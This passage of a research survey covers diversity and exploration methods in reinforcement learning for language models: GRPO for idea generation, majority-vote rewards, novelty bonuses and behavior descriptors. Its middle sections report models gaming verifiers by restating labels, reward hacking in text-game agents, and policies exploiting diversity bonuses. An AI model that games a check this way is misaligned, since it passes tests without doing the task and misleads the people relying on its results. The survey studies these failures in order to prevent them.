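In one task, the ideas were changes to a program that trains a small model on mathematics, and the reward was that model's accuracy. In the other, they were changes to a program that trains a small language model from scratch, and the reward was higher when the model predicted text better. An idea scored zero if its code failed.

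The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on the mathematics task and from 0.194 to 0.246 on the second task. The best reward in each epoch fluctuated but did not trend upward on either task. On the second task, 51 of the first 128 ideas made one of two simple changes, either swapping a normalization layer or averaging the model's parameters over several checkpoints. By the end, 119 of 128 did. Ideas that followed long reasoning failed to run more often, and the model's reasoning became shorter.

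Part of the problem was a wrong objective, because Si and colleagues wanted one excellent idea and GRPO maximizes the average score. Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.50, while an ambitious one scores 0.69 when it works, which is 20% of the time, and 0 otherwise. Their averages are 0.50 and 0.14, so maximizing the average favors the safe idea.

But the policy also did poorly by that standard. The unmodified mathematics program scored 0.48, so proposing no change would have beaten the final average of 0.343. Easy ideas may have raised the reward quickly and drawn the policy away from ideas that were harder to get working but better in the end. That would be deception, and this is the most plausible of the three cases examined here. Too little training could also explain the low average. A useful test would be to give partial credit for progress on ambitious ideas, as the waypoints did in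 the maze.

Si and colleagues also tried an evolutionary search that stores earlier ideas with their scores and doesn't change the model's parameters. At first, half of the new ideas come from prompts that show successful earlier ideas and ask the model to combine them, and half from prompts that show random earlier ideas and ask for something completely different. The share of combinations grows over time.

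Within ten epochs, the search found a method that scored 69.4% on the mathematics task. The starting program scored 48.0%, and the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same task scored 68.8%. On the other task, the search cut the time to reach a target performance from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

The comparison with GRPO was uncontrolled, because the search used Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, all stronger models than Qwen3-30B. Sonnet found the 69.4% method in the second epoch, helped by precise tuning of the training settings. In a fairer test, GPT-5 produced the same number of ideas with and without the search, and the search did better from the first epoch after the initial batch. Reusing earlier ideas evidently helped, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of asking for different ideas.

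Si and colleagues tested a diversity mechanism with GRPO that penalized ideas for sharing words with ideas from the previous epoch. Similarity between ideas stayed steady, but reward was not clearly better than in the main run. They stopped this test early, and word overlap doesn't show whether two descriptions propose the same change. Putting earlier ideas into the prompt during GRPO training didn't noticeably help either.

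One of Sonnet's own ideas was a novelty bonus that rewarded the small mathematics model for responses worded differently from others in their group. With this bonus, the program scored 19.2%, compared with 48.0% without changes. The bonus went to wrong responses as well as right ones, so this single run is another reason to be wary of rewarding unusual failures.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) changes the objective to favor the best outcomes, by maximizing

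$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward and a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on high rewards. With $\beta = 10$, the safe idea from the earlier example counts for $e^{5}$, or 148, while the ambitious one averages $0.2\,e^{6.9} + 0.8$, or about 199. The ambitious idea now wins.

This corrects the mismatch between the average and the best, but it could make deception worse. *CURIO* (2026) notes that a larger $\beta$ may reduce exploration of promising directions that score low now. An unfinished idea with a reward of 0.3 would count for only 20, even if a few more changes would make it the best. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* partly counters this by storing earlier solutions and giving rarely used ones a bonus when choosing which to continue from.

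### A majority vote as the reward

Some methods train on problems without an answer key by treating the policy's most common answer as correct. If 25 of 64 responses end in 12 and 20 end in 15, those ending in 12 earn the reward, even if 15 is correct. Training on this reward will probably widen 12's lead in the next vote.

In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by majority vote on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, then tested it on the same problems. It solved 16.7% of them with one attempt and the same share with sixteen, so it solved five problems essentially every time and never solved the other 25. Before training, the model had solved 32.4% within sixteen attempts.

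The objective is wrong here, because agreement is only a stand-in for correctness. Zhou and colleagues' method, EVOL-RL, keeps the vote but adds a novelty score:

$$u_i = 1 - \big(\alpha\,\bar{s}_i + (1-\alpha)\,m_i\big)$$

Here $\bar{s}_i$ is the response's average similarity to others on the same side of the vote, $m_i$ is its similarity to the closest response on either side, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A response with similarities of 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.15, while one with 0.6 and 0.7 scores 0.35.

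EVOL-RL rescales these novelty scores to run from 0 to 1 separately within the majority and the minority, which gives $\tilde{u}_i$. A majority response earns $0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde{u}_i$, and a minority response earns $-1 + 0.5\,\tilde{u}_i$. The least novel majority response therefore gets 0.5 and the most novel minority response gets −0.5, so novelty can't directly raise a minority response's reward above a majority response's, even when the majority is wrong.

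The full method also uses an entropy bonus and a higher clipping bound. The table gives pass@1 and pass@16, in percent, for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2025. The base model scored 5.5 on pass@1 and 30.0 on pass@16.

| Training | Trained on MATH-500 | Trained on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 7.2 / 29.9 | 4.6 / 18.5 |
| EVOL-RL without novelty | 11.1 / 34.8 | 15.9 / 37.4 |
| EVOL-RL without entropy bonus | 14.7 / 34.3 | 6.6 / 27.8 |
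| EVOL-RL without higher clipping bound | 11.4 / 31.3 | 8.1 / 31.1 |
| EVOL-RL, full method | 16.1 / 41.9 | 17.1 / 42.0 |

With MATH-500 as the training set, adding novelty to the other two components raised pass@1 by 5.0 points and pass@16 by 7.1. With AIME 2024, it added only 1.2 and 4.6 points, and the other two components had already produced most of the gain over majority voting. Zhou and colleagues also added all three components to GRPO with true answers, which raised pass@16 by 7% to 12% on the AIME tests, but that gain can't be attributed to novelty alone.

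EVOL-RL improved the objective it was training on. With voting alone, the accuracy of the majority answer leveled off, but with EVOL-RL it later began to rise again. Some wrong majorities must have become right ones, even though the reward never favored a minority answer. This is probably because the policy kept using more methods on problems where the vote was right, and some of those methods carried over to problems where it was wrong. The majority answer can improve in this way because the policy supplies the votes, whereas a verifier with a fixed flaw doesn't improve when the policy does.

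### Shortcuts that a verifier accepts

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied logic tasks in which a model sees labeled examples and must find a general rule that explains the labels. The verifier checked only whether the answer gave each example the right label, so some models passed by restating the labels without finding a rule. To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed the objects in the task and checked the same answer again, because only a general rule still works after the renaming.

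Models trained with RLVR, including the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, sometimes took this shortcut, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never did. The shortcut appeared 40 times across the ten easier levels of the test and 458 times across the ten harder ones.

These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so a controlled training experiment is better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model with the same recipe but different verifiers. The model trained with the original verifier increasingly gave answers that passed that verifier's check but failed after renaming. When the verifier included the renaming, the gap between pass rates before and after renaming stayed near zero.

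The objective was wrong because the shortcut and the real rule earned the same reward. The better verifier changed which answers earned full reward, whereas in the maze the original reward was already highest at the goal and waypoints only made the goal easier to reach. The verifier experiment varied only the verifier, so it did not test a diversity mechanism.

Rising reward can hide this kind of failure. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that expected reward depends only on how many responses the verifier accepts. Reward can therefore rise while a growing share of the accepted responses are wrong.

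Training seems more likely to spread a shortcut when it works on many problems. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, so they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right product and one wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted responses. When the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, training cut this share to 2.5%. When it was the same for all 64, the share ended at 16.0% on average, though results varied widely between runs.

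Training on a problem that rejects an answer makes that answer less likely on the other problems too, because the problems share parameters. When each problem had separate parameters, the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer made almost no difference.

### Why diversity can't correct the objective

A diversity mechanism changes which accepted responses the policy keeps, but it doesn't distinguish valid responses from invalid ones. It might therefore help a policy find more ways to exploit a flawed verifier. This is an inference, since none of these experiments adds a diversity mechanism while keeping the same flawed verifier.

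Suppose the verifier accepts five ordinary solutions, each with a nearest similarity of 0.9, and one unusual shortcut with a nearest similarity of 0.4. A bonus like ExTra's would give the ordinary solutions 0.1 each and the shortcut 0.6. Requiring a correct answer doesn't prevent this, because in practice "correct" means that the verifier accepted it. The bonus could also work against the suppression that Li, Pandey and Chen found, because a shortcut that the verifier accepts on few problems will tend to be rare.

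An archive could have the same problem. Archives for language models often keep the shortest accepted solution of each kind, and a shortcut may well be shorter than a real solution. But an archive might also preserve valid solutions until someone repairs the verifier, or make unfamiliar shortcuts easier for people to spot.

A policy can also exploit the diversity reward itself. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) introduced DIVER, which caps that reward to limit such exploitation and also requires a correct answer.

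*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) is the closest existing test of better exploration under a wrong objective. Çağatan and Zhao turned small grid-based games into text and trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on them. In several games, the reward the model receives differs from a hidden score for what the designers wanted. Training widened the gap between the two, as models settled on locally rewarding behavior before finding safer alternatives. Entropy regularization, prompts to explore and finer credit assignment did not fix this. Çağatan and Zhao do not list a novelty bonus or an archive among the remedies they tried.

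### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares diversity methods on a language task whose reward had already been shown to be deceptive. Such a test could be based on the earlier example of a quick method and a general method. It would need an exact verifier, to rule out a wrong objective, and a base model that sometimes succeeds with the general method, to rule out sparse reward. The star-graph task would not work, because the model never solved the hard graphs. The easy and hard problems should also look alike, so that the policy can't choose a different method for each.

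The first step would be to train a copy of the model that must use the general method. If that copy reaches nearly full reward while ordinary GRPO stalls at about half, the model can learn the better method, but the reward is leading it toward other methods.

The main comparison would then have four versions: GRPO alone, GRPO with entropy held at a chosen level, GRPO with a novelty bonus, and GRPO with replay from an archive that stores solutions for each method. Each version should get the same tuning effort and the same total compute, including the compute used to fill the archive or judge novelty. Replay from an archive of ordinary samples would be a useful control, because much of EliteReplay's benefit came from replay alone. The main result would be how many runs end up using the general method, measured over enough seeds to tell a real difference from luck.

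The example suggests that the details of the bonus matter a great deal. Suppose only the general method earns a bonus of size $b$. If the bonus requires a correct answer, the general method's average reward is $0.2(1+b)$, so $b$ has to exceed 1.5 for it to overtake the quick method. If every attempt with the general method earns the bonus, correct or not, $b$ only has to exceed 0.3, but the policy may then learn to collect the bonus by failing in unusual ways. Replay could give the general method practice regardless of its current average reward.

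Two variations would help explain the result. In one, the model would first practice the general method until it succeeded 60% of the time. The reward would then favor that method from the start, so any advantage from overcoming deception should disappear. In the other, the verifier would also accept a known wrong answer, to test whether diversity mechanisms make a flawed objective worse.

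## Choosing what counts as a different solution

In a test of deceptive rewards, a novelty bonus or an archive can help the general method only if the behavior descriptor distinguishes that method from the quick one. The descriptor must record enough to separate the two methods, but not so much that every rewording counts as a new solution. The clearest evidence of how much this choice matters comes from simulated robots.

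### Which differences to ignore

*Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) tested novelty search on a simple, fully controlled problem. Each candidate consisted of four points on a 100 × 100 grid. All four started in one corner and moved a few squares with each mutation. The search succeeded when the first point reached the opposite corner, regardless of where the other three were. When the descriptor included all four points, 29 of 70 runs had not succeeded after two million evaluations. When it included only the first point, the search took 63,440 evaluations on average.

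The grid is symmetrical about the diagonal from start to goal, so a point above that line has the same prospects as its mirror image below. Folding the grid in half along this diagonal, so that each pair shares a descriptor, reduced the number of evaluations to 27,427. Folding along the other diagonal made the space just as small, but it paired points near the start with points near the goal, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. A smaller descriptor space therefore helps only if the merged solutions have similar potential, which Kistemaker and Whiteson define by how good their descendants are likely to be.

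Kistemaker and Whiteson also ran novelty search in mazes, describing a robot's behavior either by its final position or by its position at eight times during the run. Final position worked better in a medium maze, and there was no significant difference in the hard maze that Lehman and Stanley used. In a star-shaped maze, final position did much worse. Many robots got stuck in the same narrow corridors, so controllers with different potential may have looked identical when judged by final position, though Kistemaker and Whiteson could not confirm this. They conclude that finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving the original problem.

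Too much detail can also be a problem outside mazes. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (Gomes, Urbano and Christensen, 2013) studied a task in which a swarm of robots had to share a charging station, and found that some descriptors made the space too large to search well. Simple summaries of a whole simulation were enough to find good solutions.

### Variety that doesn't lead to the goal

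A descriptor is *aligned* with quality if finding new behavior also tends to produce better behavior. Final position is well aligned in an enclosed maze, because a robot that keeps finding new stopping places will eventually stop at the goal. *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and colleagues, 2015) studied alignment in a fairly easy maze, where a poorly aligned descriptor often slowed the search. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) then used harder mazes to test whether the search would fail altogether.

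The poorly aligned descriptor recorded whether the robot mostly faced north, east, south or west during each fifth of its run. That gives 4⁵, or 1,024, possible patterns, and a search can produce all of them without reaching the goal. The experiment tested 15 combinations of algorithm and descriptor, running each combination 20 times in each of three mazes.

Every method reliably solved the small maze. In the two larger mazes, every method that used only the direction descriptor did worse than a search guided by distance to the goal. Only one of these direction-only methods found any solutions in the hardest maze, and it found two across 20 runs. Methods that used final position, alone or with direction, all beat the distance-guided search.

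Pugh, Soros and Stanley wanted a collection of good solutions with different direction patterns. In the hardest maze, searching for new final positions produced a better collection of this kind than searching for new direction patterns did. A method that rewarded both kinds of novelty, with local competition on quality, was among the best in all three mazes. How much a poorly aligned descriptor hurts seems to depend on the maze's difficulty, since Feiden and Garcke's MAP-Elites solved the same share of their smaller mazes with either descriptor.

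*Quality Diversity* suggests testing whether a descriptor is aligned with the objective by running novelty search on the descriptor alone and checking that it beats a search guided only by the objective. For a language model, the closest equivalent of final position in a maze is the final answer, but a policy can guess the right answer without learning any mathematics.

### Learning a descriptor

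Hand-made descriptors depend on what their designers think to measure. *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* (Gomes and Christensen, 2013) looks for general measures that need no redesign for each swarm task. *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search* (Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen) proposes learning the descriptor instead.

AURORA, a QD method for robots, learns a descriptor from recordings of behavior. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them, and uses those numbers as the descriptor. As the search finds new behaviors, AURORA retrains the network and recalculates the descriptors of the solutions in its archive. AutoQD computes descriptors from how often each policy visits different states and takes different actions there. It compresses this information so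 that policies that behave alike get similar descriptors.

Neither method needs a person to name the important features. But compression tends to keep whatever varies most, whether or not it matters for the task, and in text that could easily be length or wording. To capture which differences matter, a developer can collect pairs of responses, have people or a language model label each pair as equivalent or different, and train a classifier to predict the labels.

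### Three solutions to one equation

Suppose a policy writes three correct solutions to $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$:

- The left side is $(x-2)(x-3)$, so $x$ is 2 or 3.
- We need two numbers with a product of 6 and a sum of 5. They are 2 and 3, which are therefore the roots.
- By the quadratic formula, $x = (5 \pm 1)/2$, which gives 3 and 2.

Two of these solutions factor the equation but are worded differently, and the third uses the formula. Each solution's score in the table is the share of the other two that the descriptor classifies as different from it.

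| Descriptor | Groups | Factoring | Factoring, reworded | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | All three together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wording | Each one separate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy | Factoring together, formula separate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The answer and wording descriptors both give the three solutions equal credit, so neither favors the rarer method. The wording descriptor would also give full credit to a fourth solution that factored the equation but was worded differently. Kistemaker and Whiteson's idea of potential supports grouping solutions by strategy. A model would learn much the same thing from the two factoring solutions, while the formula also solves equations such as $x^2 - 5x + 5 = 0$, which can't be factored using whole numbers.

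### A trained judge of equivalence

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this same score in a method called DARLING. A trained classifier determines which rollouts in a group are equivalent, and DARLING multiplies each rollout's diversity score by its quality reward. A wrong mathematical answer has a quality of zero, so it gets no reward however novel it is. However, as with ExpDis's bonus, a correct response that resembles most of the others can still score below average and become less likely.

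The classifier learned from human labels for everyday prompts and, for mathematics, from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's judgments of solutions written by eight models.

Li and colleagues also replaced the classifier with a wording measure, the share of a response's four-word sequences that appear in no other response in the group. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's average results on four mathematics competitions, and then the number of distinct responses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave to everyday prompts.

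| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@128 (%) | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 50.2 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 23.4 | 53.4 | 2.08 |
| Wording measure | 22.5 | 54.5 | 3.59 |
| Trained classifier (DARLING) | 26.9 | 61.0 | 5.49 |

In mathematics, the results depended mostly on the choice of descriptor. With the wording measure, the policy often earned the bonus by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. The two measures may also differ in their typical size, which would change how strong the bonus is as well as what it rewards. ExTra's comparison of embeddings with four-token sequences also suggested that the choice of descriptor matters.

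The count of distinct responses is weaker evidence than pass@128, because the benchmark that counts them uses a classifier trained on the same human labels as DARLING's classifier. Pass@128 doesn't depend on those labels.

On everyday prompts, much of DARLING's improvement in quality over the GRPO baseline came from not dividing advantages by the standard deviation, rather than from its diversity reward. Removing that division from GRPO raised its win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on one benchmark, where DARLING reached 55.2%, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing, where DARLING reached 68.8%. The number of distinct responses rose only slightly, to 2.28, so the diversity reward is still the likely reason for DARLING's greater variety.

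### Wording and formulas with safeguards

DIVER, the method from *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, has two main versions. One rewards a response for sharing few word sequences with the rest of its group, as measured by the standard metric BLEU. The other rewards a response according to the share of its formulas that no other response contains. Both give the bonus only to correct responses, cap it, and reduce its weight during training.

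When wrong responses could also earn the bonus, responses became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped responses from growing, but accuracy stayed poor.

The paper also includes a proof that the bonus can't change which policy is best. The proof relies on a standard result about bonuses that cancel out by the end of an episode, but DIVER's bonuses don't cancel out. Each finished response keeps some extra reward that depends on its diversity, so two equally correct responses can earn different rewards. The method is meant to favor more diverse responses, but the experiment with wrong responses shows that this preference can do harm.

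With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, changing the descriptor had a small and inconsistent effect. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 40.7% for the baseline, GRPO with a higher clipping bound, 42.3% with the BLEU measure and 43.0% with the formula measure. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, the averages were 55.2%, 58.4% and 56.5%, respectively. A wording measure worked better here than in DARLING's mathematics experiment, possibly because DIVER's cap and shrinking weight reduced the reward available for meaningless variation.

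In another comparison, a descriptor that covered only the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens of each response gave worse results than one that covered the whole response. This is a little surprising, because Zhou and Li found that RLVR removes alternatives mainly at the opening. A strategy may be hard to identify from the opening alone, even if it is already determined there.

### Hidden states and gradients

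Tuyls and colleagues take their descriptor from the policy's own hidden states. Their method, RepExp, averages the last layer's states over a response to get a vector $h$, and gives the response a bonus proportional to

$$h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top$$

where the sum covers all the rollouts in the group and $\lambda$ is a constant. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and three vectors have length 1, with two identical and the third at right angles to them. The identical pair score 1/2.1, or 0.48 each, and the third scores 1/1.1, or 0.91. The formula works like a count that also handles partial similarity, since responses that point the same way share the credit.

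Before using this descriptor in training, Tuyls and colleagues tested it by sampling a large pool of responses and choosing the most varied ones to check. On the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle similar to Countdown, finding a correct answer took less than half as many checks when they averaged over all tokens as when they used only the final token. The method helped weak models little and sometimes made their results worse. It also failed with high-temperature samples, probably because incoherent text has unusual hidden states.

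After training, RepExp's advantage over GRPO was larger on two easier mathematics benchmarks than on AIME 2024. On the two easier benchmarks, it matched GRPO's pass@256 with 5.6 and 13.4 times fewer samples. Its responses were also less likely under the base model, which suggests that it did more than increase the probability of responses that were already likely. But an unlikely response may still use a strategy that is common in the base model's responses.

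Liang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?*, describe responses by how they would change the model. In their method, G2RL, each token contributes the vector

$$\phi_t = W(e_t - p_t)$$

where $e_t$ marks the token the model wrote, $p_t$ holds the probabilities of all the tokens it could have written, and $W$ is the output layer's matrix. A token the model was sure of contributes almost nothing. The average of these vectors over a response approximates the direction in which training on it would push the model, and needs no extra backward pass. The novelty score is then

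$$\nu_i = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} S_{ij}^2}$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between two responses' vectors, and the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1 and count correct responses about seven times as heavily as wrong ones. A response with a similarity of 0.9 to all the others scores 0.44, and one with a similarity of 0.2 scores 0.98. G2RL increases the reward for correct responses with high scores. It also increases the penalty for wrong ones with high scores, so a wrong response that resembles the correct ones loses less.

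Of these descriptors, this one is closest to Kistemaker and Whiteson's idea of potential, because it concerns what a response would lead to. However, it is probably still affected by wording, since each vector depends on the exact tokens.

Qwen3-4B-Base trained with GRPO averaged 36.8% pass@1 and 57.4% pass@16 over four mathematics benchmarks. The averages were 40.9% and 63.6% with an entropy bonus, 42.0% and 64.4% with EVOL-RL, and 43.3% and 66.1% with G2RL. EVOL-RL, which measures novelty with embeddings from another model, scored between one and two points below G2RL on both measures. The two methods also calculate the reward differently, so we can't tell from this gap which descriptor is better.

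Whether GRPO or G2RL looks more diverse depends on the descriptor. On AIME 2025, average similarity between gradient vectors was 0.208 for GRPO and 0.064 for G2RL, which makes G2RL look more diverse. Average similarity between embeddings was 0.738 for GRPO and 0.769 for G2RL, which makes G2RL look slightly less diverse. Liang and colleagues conclude that embeddings are an unreliable guide, since G2RL solves more problems. But G2RL's training rewarded low gradient similarity, so its low score on that measure is expected. Determining which descriptor was right would require a separate count of strategies.

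### The descriptors compared

The table covers the main descriptors researchers have used with language models and the two from the mazes. Pass@k doesn't depend on any of them, but it doesn't count strategies, so the last column also lists any separate check on variety.

| Descriptor | What it separates | Cost | How to satisfy it without a new strategy | Independent measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
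| Final position (mazes) | Stopping places | Very low | Set off at a new angle where there are no walls | Reaching the goal |
| Direction of travel (mazes) | Patterns of turning | Very low | Drive around inside a dead end | Reaching the goal |
| Final answer (Song and colleagues) | Answers | Very low | Guess | Pass@k |
| Judge's groups (Uniqueness-Aware RL) | Overall approaches | A large model reads every group | Make one method look like another | Human solution ideas for 20 problems |
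| Equivalence classifier (DARLING) | Meaning or method | A trained classifier compares pairs | Exploit the classifier's mistakes | Pass@k; the count of distinct responses shares its labels |
| Embeddings (ExTra, EVOL-RL, SetPO) | Meaning of the text | A small extra model | Change the presentation or add a digression | Pass@k |
| Word sequences (DIVER) | Wording | Very low | Rephrase or switch languages | Pass@k |
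| Formulas (DIVER) | Equations | Very low | Rename a variable | Pass@k |
| Surprise to the starting model (Maniparambil and colleagues) | Improbable tokens | A pass through a frozen model | Use odd phrasing | Pass@k; labels for reasoning habits |
| Random network distillation (ExpDis) | Unfamiliar hidden states | Two small networks | Write unusual text | A classifier of mathematical approaches |
| Hidden-state directions (RepExp) | Internal representations | Low | Write incoherently | Pass@k; likelihood under the base model |
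| Gradient directions (G2RL) | Effects on the model | Low | Vary uncertain words | Pass@k; embeddings, which disagreed |
| Query structure and approach (EliteReplay) | Ways to build a query | A program and a labeling model | Add a needless join | Questions with two valid readings |
| Style (RePPO) | Code, notation, layout and checking | Very low | Reformat the solution | Pass@40 |
| Story setting (DéjàQ) | Settings of training problems | Low | Change the story | Benchmark accuracy |

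Only Uniqueness-Aware RL and ExpDis counted mathematical approaches using a measure other than the descriptor used in training. Neither study had the control runs needed to isolate the descriptor's effect. A better experiment would train the same model in separate runs, each with a different descriptor, adjust the bonuses to the same average strength, and have people group the correct solutions without knowing which run produced them.

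### When novelty doesn't predict success

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, found that novelty did not predict success in evolutionary search. They used 15 language models to improve solutions to eight tasks, including planning short routes between cities, writing prompts and discovering equations. They ran every combination of model and task twice, with 30 generations per run and ten new solutions per generation, for a total of 72,000 solutions.

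One study defined a solution's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier solution. A run's average novelty was almost unrelated to its final result. The best predictor was how often the run improved on its best solution so far, which explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as the model's ability to solve the task without the search. Within a generation, novelty was associated with improvement, but mainly when the solutions were close together.

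The novelty measure may explain part of this result. In the 60-city task, it compares routes by how many links between cities they share. Two random routes share only about two of their 60 links, so a model that proposes random routes gets a very high novelty score. A useful improvement might reverse one stretch of a good route, which changes just two links and scores close to zero. The measure therefore rewards weak models for disorder, much as RepExp gave high novelty scores to high-temperature text.

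This explanation fits the other tasks less well, because for equations and bin-packing programs Zhang and colleagues compared what the solutions did on a fixed set of inputs, which is closer to a good behavior descriptor. They acknowledge that they relied mainly on distance to the single nearest solution and that other novelty measures might give different results.

How the search selected solutions probably matters as much. It drew parents from the best-scoring 20% of the population and kept only the highest-scoring solutions. It had no protected cells like those in MAP-Elites, where a novel solution with a poor score can survive as a stepping stone to better ones. The study shows that models that happen to produce more novelty do no better under selection for quality, but it did not test whether selecting for novelty would help. Zhang and colleagues could test that on their existing tasks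 by adding an archive and comparing several descriptors, including one that measures differences only among solutions above a minimum score.
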